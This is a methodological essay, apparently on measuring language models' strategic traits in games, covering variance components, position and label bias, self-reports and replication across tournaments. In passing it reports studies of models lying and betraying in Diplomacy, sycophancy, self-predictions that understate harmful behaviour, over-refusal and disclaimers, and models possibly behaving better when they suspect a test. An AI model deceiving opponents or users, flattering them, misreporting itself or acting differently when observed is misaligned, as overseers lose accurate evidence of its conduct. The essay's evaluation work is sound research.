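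The 50 episodes with one prompt are very good evidence for a fixed-setup claim. When a claim covers only the prompt that was used, Lee and Harris count the interaction as part of the true differences between those tested, so the reliability is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 0.16) = 0.93. The same data have a reliability of only 0.46 for a claim about the model in general, and a paper that reports only the 0.93 will probably mislead readers interested in that broader claim. The US standards institute NIST makes a similar distinction in *New Report* (2026) between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

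Researchers who compare only two or three named models can use the same components without calculating a reliability. The standard error of the difference between two models is √(2 × (A/P + B/O + E/(P × O × S))), without the B/O term if the opponent is fixed. With a standard deviation of 14 points between models, the standard error is about 21 points for one prompt with 50 seeds and about 10 points for ten prompts with five seeds each.

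### Adding opponents

If the claim should also hold for other opponents, the interaction of model and opponent counts as error. If B is also 1, ten prompts with five seeds each, all against a single opponent, give 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 1 + 0.16) = 0.44 instead of 0.79.

Replacing the five seeds with five different opponents requires no extra episodes. Each model then plays every combination of ten prompts and five opponents once, and the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.16) = 0.68.

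Researchers do not have to pair every prompt with every opponent. Ten prompts and ten opponents give 100 combinations, and a researcher can choose 50 so that each prompt is paired with five opponents and each opponent with five prompts. If every model plays the same 50, the reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.16) = 0.74.

If the two interactions differ in size, the factor with the larger interaction needs more variety. For a fixed number of combinations, the error is lowest when the numbers of prompts and opponents are in proportion to A and B. If B is four times A, 36 combinations give a lower error with three prompts and twelve opponents than with six of each.

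### When a new prompt costs more than a new seed

The first table makes 50 prompts with one seed each look best, but someone has to write each prompt and check that it presents the same decision. Suppose that a new prompt costs as much as c episodes. With one opponent, the best number of seeds per prompt is approximately

S = √(c × E/A)

These are nearly the best ways to spend a budget worth 100 episodes per model, with the same variances as before:

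| Cost of a new prompt | Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Reliability across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 episode | 25 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 5 episodes | 10 | 5 | 0.79 |
| 20 episodes | 3 | 13 | 0.65 |

Even when a prompt costs as much as 20 episodes, three prompts are much better than one, which would give 0.48.

The cost c is per model, so it falls when several models share the same prompts. If a prompt costs $50 to write and check and an episode costs $1, c is 50 for one model but 5 for each of ten models. A study of many models can therefore use more prompts than a study of one or two. In Liang's battle royale, where an episode costs about $16, a $50 prompt shared by ten models costs less than a third of an episode per model.

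### An estimate from five models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied generalizability theory to language models' safety scores. Six models gave 60,112 scored answers to questions from four benchmarks, which tested for social bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through several steps, much as a harness does.

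Gringras left Gemini 3 Pro out of the reliability analysis because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions in its place. That left five models, four ways of running them (scaffolds) and four benchmarks, or 80 combinations. The models' average safety scores had a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction of model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance, so a model that looked safe on one benchmark often looked less safe on another. Gringras predicted that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the reliability to 0.51. If nearly all the remaining error came from the benchmarks, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 46 benchmarks.

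The same interaction explained only 1.9% of the variance between single answers. Most of that variance comes from differences between questions and from chance, which largely average out over hundreds of questions. The differences between the models themselves explained even less, at 1.5%, so the choice of benchmark can still matter for comparing models.

The interval is so wide because there are only five models. In the invented example, the true reliability with ten prompts and five seeds is 0.79, but a study of five models would typically produce an estimate between 0 and 0.93, even with the error variance known exactly. With ten models, the range would be 0.31 to 0.90, and with twenty, 0.56 to 0.88.

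Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the five models with replacement. A typical resample contains only three or four different models, so the interval is rough. The estimate also changed with the choice of analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0 with the data as they were before exclusions.

A study of five models can still establish specific differences between them. On the sycophancy questions, a scaffold that splits each task into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. Each model answered about 500 questions with and without the scaffold, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The study cannot establish whether an average safety score ranks models reliably, and Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on such a score.

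The result does not transfer directly to games. Resisting sycophancy and avoiding social bias are different properties, so some of the interaction may only mean that "safety" is not one trait. A study that counted one behaviour, such as broken promises, in several games might find a smaller interaction, or a larger one because the opponents react to the model.

### Which errors shrink with averaging

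Measurement choices can also distort a score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, groups the sources of error by what a researcher can do about them. Error from variation between test items, prompt rewordings and reruns shrinks as the researcher averages over more of each. Adding episodes to a single design does not reduce the effects of temperature, scoring method or the choice of scoring model. For these, the researcher can average over several settings or report how much the result changes with each.

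To support a claim about a strategic trait, researchers would average results over prompts and seeds at the temperature people normally use, and report the rate at other temperatures separately. Messing also treats a change of answer format or reasoning mode as a separate factor, because it may change what the test measures.

Many game studies use a language model to label messages as lies or threats, and the choice of that model can affect the results. Messing had three language models judge whether 141 answers from four models were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 17%. The wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three of each halved the standard error at nine times the cost. Using three judges,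 five wordings and eight reruns cost 120 times as much as one judge and one wording, and reduced the error by only another 5%.

Ignoring a source of variation, such as the judge or the prompt, makes a larger sample more misleading. In a simulation based on votes between pairs of chatbot answers, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. Their coverage was reasonable with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed them around one judge's opinion.

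The harness can have the same effect. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, by 17 models run in six harnesses. The published intervals included only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing included the variation between tasks and the interaction of model and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

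### A small pilot

Variance components from one study can be badly wrong for another. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, asked models for product recommendations and counted the brands they named. Five runs per question gave a reliability of 0.96 for telling 250 questions apart, but only 0.27 for telling apart five versions of one question. An earlier version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data. Żatuchin now recommends running a pilot and setting the number of runs to four times the ratio of chance variance to true variance, which is the formula kR/(1 − R) given earlier, with R set to 0.8.

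A reasonable pilot for a strategy game would have eight models each play every combination of eight prompts and five opponents once, for 40 episodes per model and 320 in total. With only one episode per combination, a model's reaction to a particular pairing of prompt and opponent can't be distinguished from chance variation. This matters little for planning, because averaging over more combinations reduces the error from both.

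If V, A and B are all 1 and E is 8, the pilot estimates of A and B will have standard errors of about 0.55 each, and the estimate of V will have a standard error of about 0.8. These estimates are poor but usually good enough for dividing up the episodes, because the best number of seeds depends on the square root of E/A. For example, if a new prompt uses as much of the budget as five episodes and the pilot estimate of A is four times too large or too small, the resulting plan would have a reliability of about 0.77 instead of 0.79.

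The pilot is much less useful for predicting the final reliability, because that depends on V, which is hard to estimate from only eight models. A cautious researcher would also calculate the number of episodes needed if V were half its estimate.

### Fitting the model

The usual tool is a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates all the variance components together and can handle missing episodes. In the R package lme4, which Messing uses, the formula for this design is:

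`score ~ (1|model) + (1|prompt) + (1|opponent) + (1|model:prompt) + (1|model:opponent) + (1|prompt:opponent)`

Each term in brackets specifies one variance component. In the output, the variance for `model` is V, the variance for `model:prompt` is A, the variance for `model:opponent` is B, and the residual variance is E. The estimates for prompt, opponent and their combination are needed only for absolute claims, but leaving those terms out would inflate the other estimates.

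This is an approximation for yes-or-no scores, and it becomes poor if many rates are close to 0% or 100%. A logistic version avoids the problem, and NIST recommends such models for AI evaluations. The logistic version's variances are in log-odds, not percentage points, so researchers cannot put them straight into the formula for R. They can instead simulate new episodes from the fitted model and check how well two simulated experiments agree.

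A *Bayesian hierarchical model* has the same structure but also starts with a range of plausible values for each variance. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides free software for fitting such models to AI evaluations. It treats a language model's rates under different prompts as draws from a distribution around that model's average, and the language models' averages as draws from a distribution around the group's average. This shrinks the estimates as Efron and Morris did for batters, but at several levels at once.

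Luettgau and colleagues report that the method stays stable with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. That helps when each model has played only a few episodes with each prompt, but it cannot make up for having few models. With five models, the estimate of V depends heavily on the assumed starting range, so researchers should try at least two ranges and report the result for each.

### Signs that the estimates have failed

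Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. The clearest sign of a problem is a negative estimate, since a variance cannot be negative. Negative estimates arise when scores vary less than luck alone would predict, as in Payne's win table.

Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing negative variance estimates with zero. Many programs do this automatically, and lme4 then warns of a "singular fit". A zero for the interaction of model and prompt means that the experiment could not detect one. Prompts may still matter, so the main study should use more than one. A Bayesian model avoids negative estimates and shows how large the variance could still be.

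Very wide intervals are the other common sign. In simulations that Shavelson and Webb describe, the estimate of V had large errors unless the study had at least 800 observations. Estimates of the variance between prompts or between opponents were stable only with at least eight of each. Other simulations often produced negative variance estimates when a source had only about five levels. The 320-episode pilot falls below some of these limits, which is another reason to use it only for planning.

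It also helps to refit the model without each AI model in turn, to check whether the reliability depends on a single unusual one.

### Whether prompts are a random sample

All these formulas treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, but researchers write a few that seem sensible. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected to the same assumption about test questions in 1965, arguing that experts select questions instead of drawing them at random, and that random sampling requires a population whose members one could in principle list. Nobody can list every possible prompt for a nuclear crisis. Chupilkin used a similar argument to defend testing only one wording.

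Shavelson and Webb reply with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of *exchangeability*. The prompts don't have to be drawn at random, as long as the researcher could swap them for others that might have been chosen and have no reason to expect different results. A researcher can come close to this by writing 20 versions, checking them all, and using ten picked at random.

The reply works only if the versions are interchangeable. Messing requires them to have the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. In a test with multiple-choice questions, four wordings met these conditions, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many answers to be cut off. If the cut-off answers had been counted as wrong, wording's share of the variance would have risen to 70%,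 and the researcher would have mistaken a formatting fault for sensitivity to wording.

A claim also extends only to prompts that are exchangeable with those tested. Ten rewordings by one person are at best a sample of what that person would write, and another team's prompts might differ more. Having several people write versions independently would take little extra work and would let the claim cover a wider range of prompts.

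Opponents are a harder case because five leading language models cannot substitute for human players or simple programs. A researcher could average the results against the language models to make a claim about opponents of that kind, and report the results against humans separately.

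## Ruling out consistent behaviour that is not the trait

Averaging over many prompts and opponents removes errors that differ between setups, but not a habit that a model has in all of them. If a game always lists the attack last, a model that tends to pick the last option will attack often with every prompt, opponent and seed. Its score will measure that habit rather than aggression, even though the two halves of the data agree and the confidence interval is narrow. Running more episodes will narrow the interval further without correcting the score.

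Psychologists call such a habit a *response bias*, meaning a consistent preference for a label, a position or one end of a scale, whatever the content.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from response bias. They tested 56 models (46 open-weight, ten proprietary) with 29 instruments that each measure one trait. Five instruments came from a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The researchers asked each question in a new conversation, at temperature 0, and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk.

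Their method relies on reversed items. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates the opposite. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and b is the response bias. The sign k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. If F is the respondent's average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reversed items, then

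θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.4 on the forward items and 4.0 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, which is close to neutral, and its bias is 4.2 − 3 = 1.2. If the questionnaire had only forward items, its score would have been 4.4 and it would have looked highly neurotic.

The correlation between F and R across a group shows whether its members differ mainly in the trait or in bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F then have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people, depending on the trait, and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models. Bias accounts for (1 + correlation)/2 of the stable differences, which comes to 9–16% among people and 81–90% among models.

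Five of the models answered every item of the personality questionnaire with the same number. Their answers repeated perfectly but contained no information about personality. Excluding these models lowers the share of bias among models only slightly, to between 78% and 87%.

These results also show why high reliability is not enough to establish a trait. On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. On instruments with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, the models' consistency fell to about zero. The behavioural tasks showed the same pattern. In one of them, however, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that treats gains and losses differently would appear to have a position bias.

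The bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, it fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, against 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary models' bias matched that of a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and companies have released stronger ones since these tests in April and May 2026.

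Models may still have stable traits. Questionnaire items such as "I like to go to parties" may not suit a language model. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, avoided such items by having ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how moral each word is. They treated a model's tendency to rate all words high or low as bias, and its deviations on particular words as individuality. Individuality accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% across scales. A model's deviations on one scale also matched its own deviations on the other scales better than they matched other models' deviations. The models therefore differed consistently even with response bias removed, but nobody has yet shown that these differences predict behaviour.

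### Changing labels, order and seats

Response bias affects games too. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster labelled the actions with three different pairs of neutral letters, swapped the letters within each pair and reversed the order of the actions, which gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of each game.

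In the version where both actions had equal payoffs, every model in the matching role chose the action listed first in at least 96% of its replies, even after reasoning step by step. Because each action came first in half of the versions, each was chosen 50% of the time overall, which looks like random play. The order mattered much less when the payoffs favoured one action. When Foster raised one action's top prize to eight times the base amount, the models chose that action in 95% to 99.7% of replies.

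In replies without reasoning, the order in which the actions were listed could completely determine the choice. In one game, Gemma 4 chose the action with the highest prize in 40 of 40 replies in each of the six versions that listed it first, and in 0 of 40 in each of the six that listed it second. Someone who ran only one version would have reported a perfectly stable preference.

A move's label can affect a model's choice independently of the move's position. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that three open-weight models were much more likely to make the best move when it was labelled "A" than when it was labelled "B". When they rearranged the labels, the models still favoured the letter rather than the position, so researchers have to vary both labels and positions.

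Not all studies vary the labels and order of the options. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used "Option A" for defection and "Option B" for cooperation in every condition, so a model biased towards the letter A would look selfish. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always listed A before B, and acknowledges that the effect of this fixed order is unresolved. Affonso used a better design, drawing a random pair of letters for each trial and randomising the order in each round.

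Shuffling the options cancels the bias on average but also hides it, so researchers should record the label and position of every option and report the rates for each label and position separately. For a long menu, such as Payne's 30 actions, they can list the actions from mildest to harshest in half of the episodes and in reverse order in the other half.

Models should also swap seats, as in a paired comparison, so that researchers do not mistake the effect of a seat for a model's habit.

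### Versions in which the trait predicts the opposite move

Relabelling cannot detect every habit. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that models playing a coordination game changed their answers far more often than people did. At the start, they often did so in nearly every round, even when keeping an answer could have helped the group. In a crisis game where doing nothing is the peaceful choice, a model with this habit would look aggressive whatever the labels. To detect the habit, researchers need a version of the game in which doing nothing is the aggressive choice.

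| Habit to rule out | Usual version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| Acting instead of waiting | The missiles launch only if the model orders it | The missiles launch unless the model cancels the order |
| Choosing large numbers | The model enters how many troops to send | The model enters how many troops to keep at home |
| Agreeing with others | An ally proposes an attack | An ally proposes a truce |

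In the reversed versions, an aggressive model lets the launch go ahead, keeps few troops at home and rejects the truce. A model that is instead following a habit does the opposite in the corresponding version.

With ten or more models, researchers can also use the test from Meyer and colleagues by correlating each model's rate of aggression in one version with its rate in the other. The correlation should be positive if the models differ mainly in aggression, and negative if they differ mainly in the habit.

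A reversed version may also change the decision itself. A model might refuse to order a launch but also hesitate to overrule one that somebody else has ordered, and that would be a real attitude rather than a response bias. Aggression in both versions strongly supports the label, but if a model is aggressive in only one, the researcher has to find out why before using the label.

### A model that picks the last option

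Suppose a crisis game lists two options, with "wait" first and "attack" last. Model A attacks in 36 of 40 episodes, or 90%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 96%. With 400 episodes at the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 93%. Model B attacks in 28 of 40 episodes, or 70%, so A looks more aggressive.

The researcher then lists "attack" first and runs another 40 episodes with each model:

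| | Attack listed last | Attack listed first | Average | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 15% | 52.5% | ±37.5 points |
| Model B | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | ±2.5 points |

Half the difference between the two rates is the effect of position, and their average is the attack rate without it. B's average is 15 points higher than A's, with a standard error of about 6 points. The models came out in the wrong order in the first 40 episodes because A mostly picks whichever option comes last.

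Position determined most of A's choices, so the episodes contain little information about how willing it is to attack. The 52.5% therefore does not mean that A is moderately aggressive. Higher stakes could reveal more, as Foster's larger prizes did, and so could letting the model write its move freely.

This check needs no extra episodes if the researcher plans it from the start. Twenty episodes in each order would have been enough to reveal model A's bias because it is so large. A smaller bias takes more episodes to detect.

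### Whether models can describe their own behaviour

Asking a model how it would behave is much easier than building reversed games. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether such answers are accurate. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and 25 models answered each item 30 times. The models' scores were stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs.

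Contreras then gave the same models ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of the replies. Across five traits, the average correlation between a model's self-description and people's ratings of its behaviour was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The raters agreed with one another most about how guarded the models were, but the models' own scores for guardedness correlated with those ratings at −0.14. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, although with 25 models the interval still included zero.

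Models are also poor at predicting *when* they will misbehave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or lie under pressure in various situations. The predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked just as well, at 0.28. The predictions therefore seem to draw on general knowledge of how AI systems behave, not special knowledge the models have of themselves. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves.

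Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, make the best case for self-reports. They argue that earlier studies asked about overly broad traits, so they asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the specific behaviour each task tested. For each model, they varied settings such as the temperature and the system prompt, and checked whether its answers and its behaviour changed together. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across three tasks, which measured risk-taking, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy. This is about as high as in studies of people. Answers to Big Five questions predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour.

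The result depended heavily on the shared conversation:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

When self-reports and behaviour came from separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a significant positive correlation between them overall. The correlation mostly persisted for honesty, so some self-reports do contain information about lasting behaviour. For sycophancy, the models' answers had apparently influenced what they did next. Asking a model to describe its strategy before the first move may therefore create some of the consistency that the researcher later observes. Asking in a separate conversation avoids this.

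Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make a more general objection to questionnaires. A questionnaire gives the model a short description and usually a few ready-made answers, whereas an agent has to find the relevant facts in many messages and files, devise its own actions, react to their results and work with memory and planning tools. They cite evidence that models often refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out as agents. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

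Their argument also applies to tests that look like games but consist of one short description and a choice among fixed options, such as Touchent's launch decision. A full episode with many turns is closer to what an agent does. Self-reports can still help researchers choose what to test, especially when the questions are about a specific behaviour, but a claim about strategic character should be based on what the model does in games.

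### Other explanations to check

**Misunderstood rules.** A model may attack because it wrongly believes that attacking ends the crisis peacefully. The researcher can ask it, in a separate conversation, what each combination of moves would lead to. Thirty correct answers out of 30 would put its error rate below about 10%. But a model may still fail to use what it knows. Sobotka and colleagues estimated models' beliefs about their opponents from the models' internal states, and found that in about 95% of games the best reply to those beliefs would have earned more than the move the model actually played. The test should therefore include some positions in which one move is clearly best for any style of play.

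**Inability to randomise.** Some games reward unpredictable play, such as bluffing a quarter of the time. When Foster told models to choose between two letters with unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini picked the more likely letter every time. A model that never bluffs may likewise be unable to randomise rather than especially honest. With access to a random-number tool, the six models' average error fell from 15–19 points to 3 or less. The researcher can offer this tool in the game and record whether the model uses it, since some of Foster's models often didn't use it during games.

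**Illegal moves replaced by defaults.** Suppose a model attacks on 30 of 100 turns and holds on 70, but the harness issued 40 of those holds after invalid replies. The model attacked on 30 of the 60 turns it decided itself, or 50%. If the other 40 replies had been valid, its rate over all 100 turns could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%. Reporting this range shows whether the claim holds in the worst case. Foster kept a temperature setting for the open-weight models only if at least 95% of replies in a first batch were valid. At that rate, the range would be at most five percentage points wide.

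**Role-play requested by the prompt.** A model may be erratic because the prompt describes its character as unpredictable, as Payne's did for the leader of State Beta. Running the game with no description of the character, and again with the opposite one, tests for this. If the behaviour changes with the description, the change shows how the model follows instructions. The format of the description may also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares several formats in the prisoner's dilemma across four models.

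Training data includes a great deal about famous games, so a model may recognise the game or the test and repeat a textbook answer. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called the two moves blue and yellow and never named the game. This makes the game harder to identify, but a model can still recognise the pattern of payoffs, so the researcher should also ask it in a separate conversation whether it recognises the game.

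A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their study cannot rule this out for the frontier models that almost never misbehaved. A partial check is to compare episodes that openly mention a study with episodes that look like ordinary work. A large difference in behaviour means the label may not apply outside tests, but finding no difference doesn't rule out the problem, because the model may have recognised both as tests.

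**Errors by an AI judge.** Style may affect which messages an AI judge labels as lies. In Contreras's data, AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A judge may also label honest mistakes as lies. To reduce such errors, it needs the information the model had when it wrote the message.

People should label a random sample of messages from each model without knowing which model wrote them. If the judge catches a share c of the real lies and wrongly flags a share f of the honest messages, then

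true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of the messages from each of two models and catches 90% of real lies. If it wrongly flags 5% of the first model's honest messages, that model's true rate of lying is 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. If it wrongly flags 8% of the second model's, perhaps because that model writes longer messages, the true rate is 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. The first model lies more than twice as often, although the judge flags both at the same rate.

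Detecting this three-point difference in the judge's false-alarm rate would take about 1,060 human-labelled honest messages per model. When lies are rare, it is more practical to have people check every flagged message, and a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many lies the judge missed.

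## Testing the claim in other games and later model versions

If a model still attacks after a researcher has swapped the labels, the order and the seats, it has a real tendency to attack in that game. That tendency may not appear in other games or in the developer's next release, though researchers who publish descriptions of a model's character usually assume it will appear in both.

### Seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments

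Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each earns 3 points; if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round (10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament), and the prompt included this probability.

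Six of the tournaments each began with 24 players: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. The best-known strategy, Tit for Tat, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In each of five phases, every player played every other player, and after each phase the higher-scoring strategies gained copies and lower-scoring ones lost them. The seventh tournament had three language models, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a player that moves at random. The language models made nearly 32,000 decisions across the seven tournaments.

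The study describes each model's style by how often it cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. Forgiveness is the rate of cooperation right after the opponent has exploited the model. Two tournaments used older models, and these are the rates in the other five:

| Tournament | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 3% | 16% | did not play |
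| 25% chance of ending | 2% | 19% | did not play |
| 75% chance of ending | 0% | 17% | did not play |
| 10%, with a random player put back each phase | 11% | 23% | did not play |
| 10%, mostly language models | 9% | 47% | 63% |

GPT-4o mini was more forgiving than Gemini all five times, but the models' forgiveness rates were much less stable than their ranking. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 16% in the first tournament to 47% in the last, although the model, the prompt and the chance of the game ending were the same. The main difference between the two tournaments was the opponents. Gemini's rate also roughly tripled, so the change seems to be due largely to the setup.

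Claude played only in the last tournament, so its 63% should be compared with the 47% and 9% from that tournament, not with the lower rates from the others. The 16-point gap between Claude and GPT would need about 80 independent occasions per model to be statistically significant.

### What 32,000 decisions can support

This many decisions give a good measure of how the models behave in these tournaments, but they are much weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere, because they all come from one game with one prompt.

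Some of the rates also come from very few decisions. GPT's 17% in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending appears to be one case in six, which gives an exact interval from 0.4% to 64%.

For claims about survival, each tournament counts as one episode, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main tournaments once. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16 and GPT died out by the third phase, although their average scores per move were close, at 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT. The rule for copying players squares each strategy's relative score, so small advantages compound, and a rerun might end quite differently.

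The press treated these results as evidence of general character. 404 Media's headline, *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say*, names ChatGPT, a product that has run on many different models. "Catastrophically" also depends on a single tournament, the one with a 75% chance of ending, in which GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% of its moves and Gemini on 2%. GPT-4o mini cooperated only two or three percentage points more often than Gemini in the three tournaments with a 10% chance of ending, and 10 points more often in the one with a 25% chance. A more accurate headline would have been "GPT-4o mini keeps cooperating when a match is about to end."

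### From the prisoner's dilemma to nuclear crises

Payne saw strong parallels between his later nuclear study and these tournaments. The most obvious comparison does not support this, because the most forgiving model in the tournaments came from the same company as the later model he called a hawk.

In the last tournament, Claude was the most forgiving model, followed by GPT and then Gemini. In the nuclear games, GPT used tactical weapons least often, followed by Gemini and then Claude. Only one of the three pairs, GPT and Gemini, kept its order, and chance alone would preserve one or two. These results give no reason to think that the order carries over between games, though three models are too few to rule it out.

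The models' reactions to a short future do not match either. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o mini cooperated more when the match was likely to end soon, while Gemini became ruthless. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a crisis had a deadline. This comparison is loose, since a match that may end at any moment is different from one with a known last turn.

Payne could reply that forgiveness and aggression are different behaviours, and that a model can escalate readily and still be quick to make peace. This is reasonable, and a researcher could test it with his logs by picking out the turns on which the opponent acted more aggressively than it had signalled, then counting how often each model declined to escalate on the next turn. If Claude did so most often, there would be a real parallel.

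Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because the game and the models changed together. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 3 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running the three newer models through the prisoner's dilemma would separate the effects of the two changes, and it would take little compute because each decision needs only a short prompt.

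### Claude's reputation in Diplomacy

Every's Diplomacy games led to one of the best-known claims about a model's strategic character. Its June 2025 article said that Claude often chose peace over victory. Every made a stronger claim on the launch site Product Hunt, where it wrote that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing" and that o3 won by lying and backstabbing. Every's line-up of 18 models included three Claude models, so "Claude" in the article could mean any of them.

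Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* mentions dozens of games, some lasting as long as 36 hours. If three dozen games had divided their seven seats evenly among 18 models, each model would have played 14. If a model never showed a behavior in those 14 games, that record would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, as with Claude's 14 seats in the nuclear games.

In autumn 2026, a widely shared chart gave Claude models the opposite reputation, as the ones that lie and betray most. The number of games or the definition of a lie could reverse a ranking without any change in the models, so a reader would need to trace the chart to whoever ran the games and look for both details before concluding that Claude had changed.

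Suppose model A makes 60 promises per game and breaks 6, while model B makes 10 and breaks 3. A breaks twice as many promises per game, but B breaks 30% of its promises and A only 10%. Which model looks worse depends on whether a chart shows the number of broken promises per game or the percentage broken.

A model may also break a promise because it changed its plan. To distinguish planned lies from changes of plan, Shi and colleagues had each model write a private plan before its public announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted the model's private plan. Even a planned lie need not be a betrayal, as when Llama players announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

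The prompts and opponents can also differ between two sets of Diplomacy games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports that Every's team later reworked the text that describes the board to the models, and the instructions may push players towards attack or leave the style open. A 2026 model that plays against six other 2026 models may face more betrayals than Claude Opus 4 did, and some of its own betrayals may be retaliation. Finding out whether Claude changed would require running Claude Opus 4 and a current Claude model in the same harness, against the same opponents, and applying the same definition of betrayal to both.

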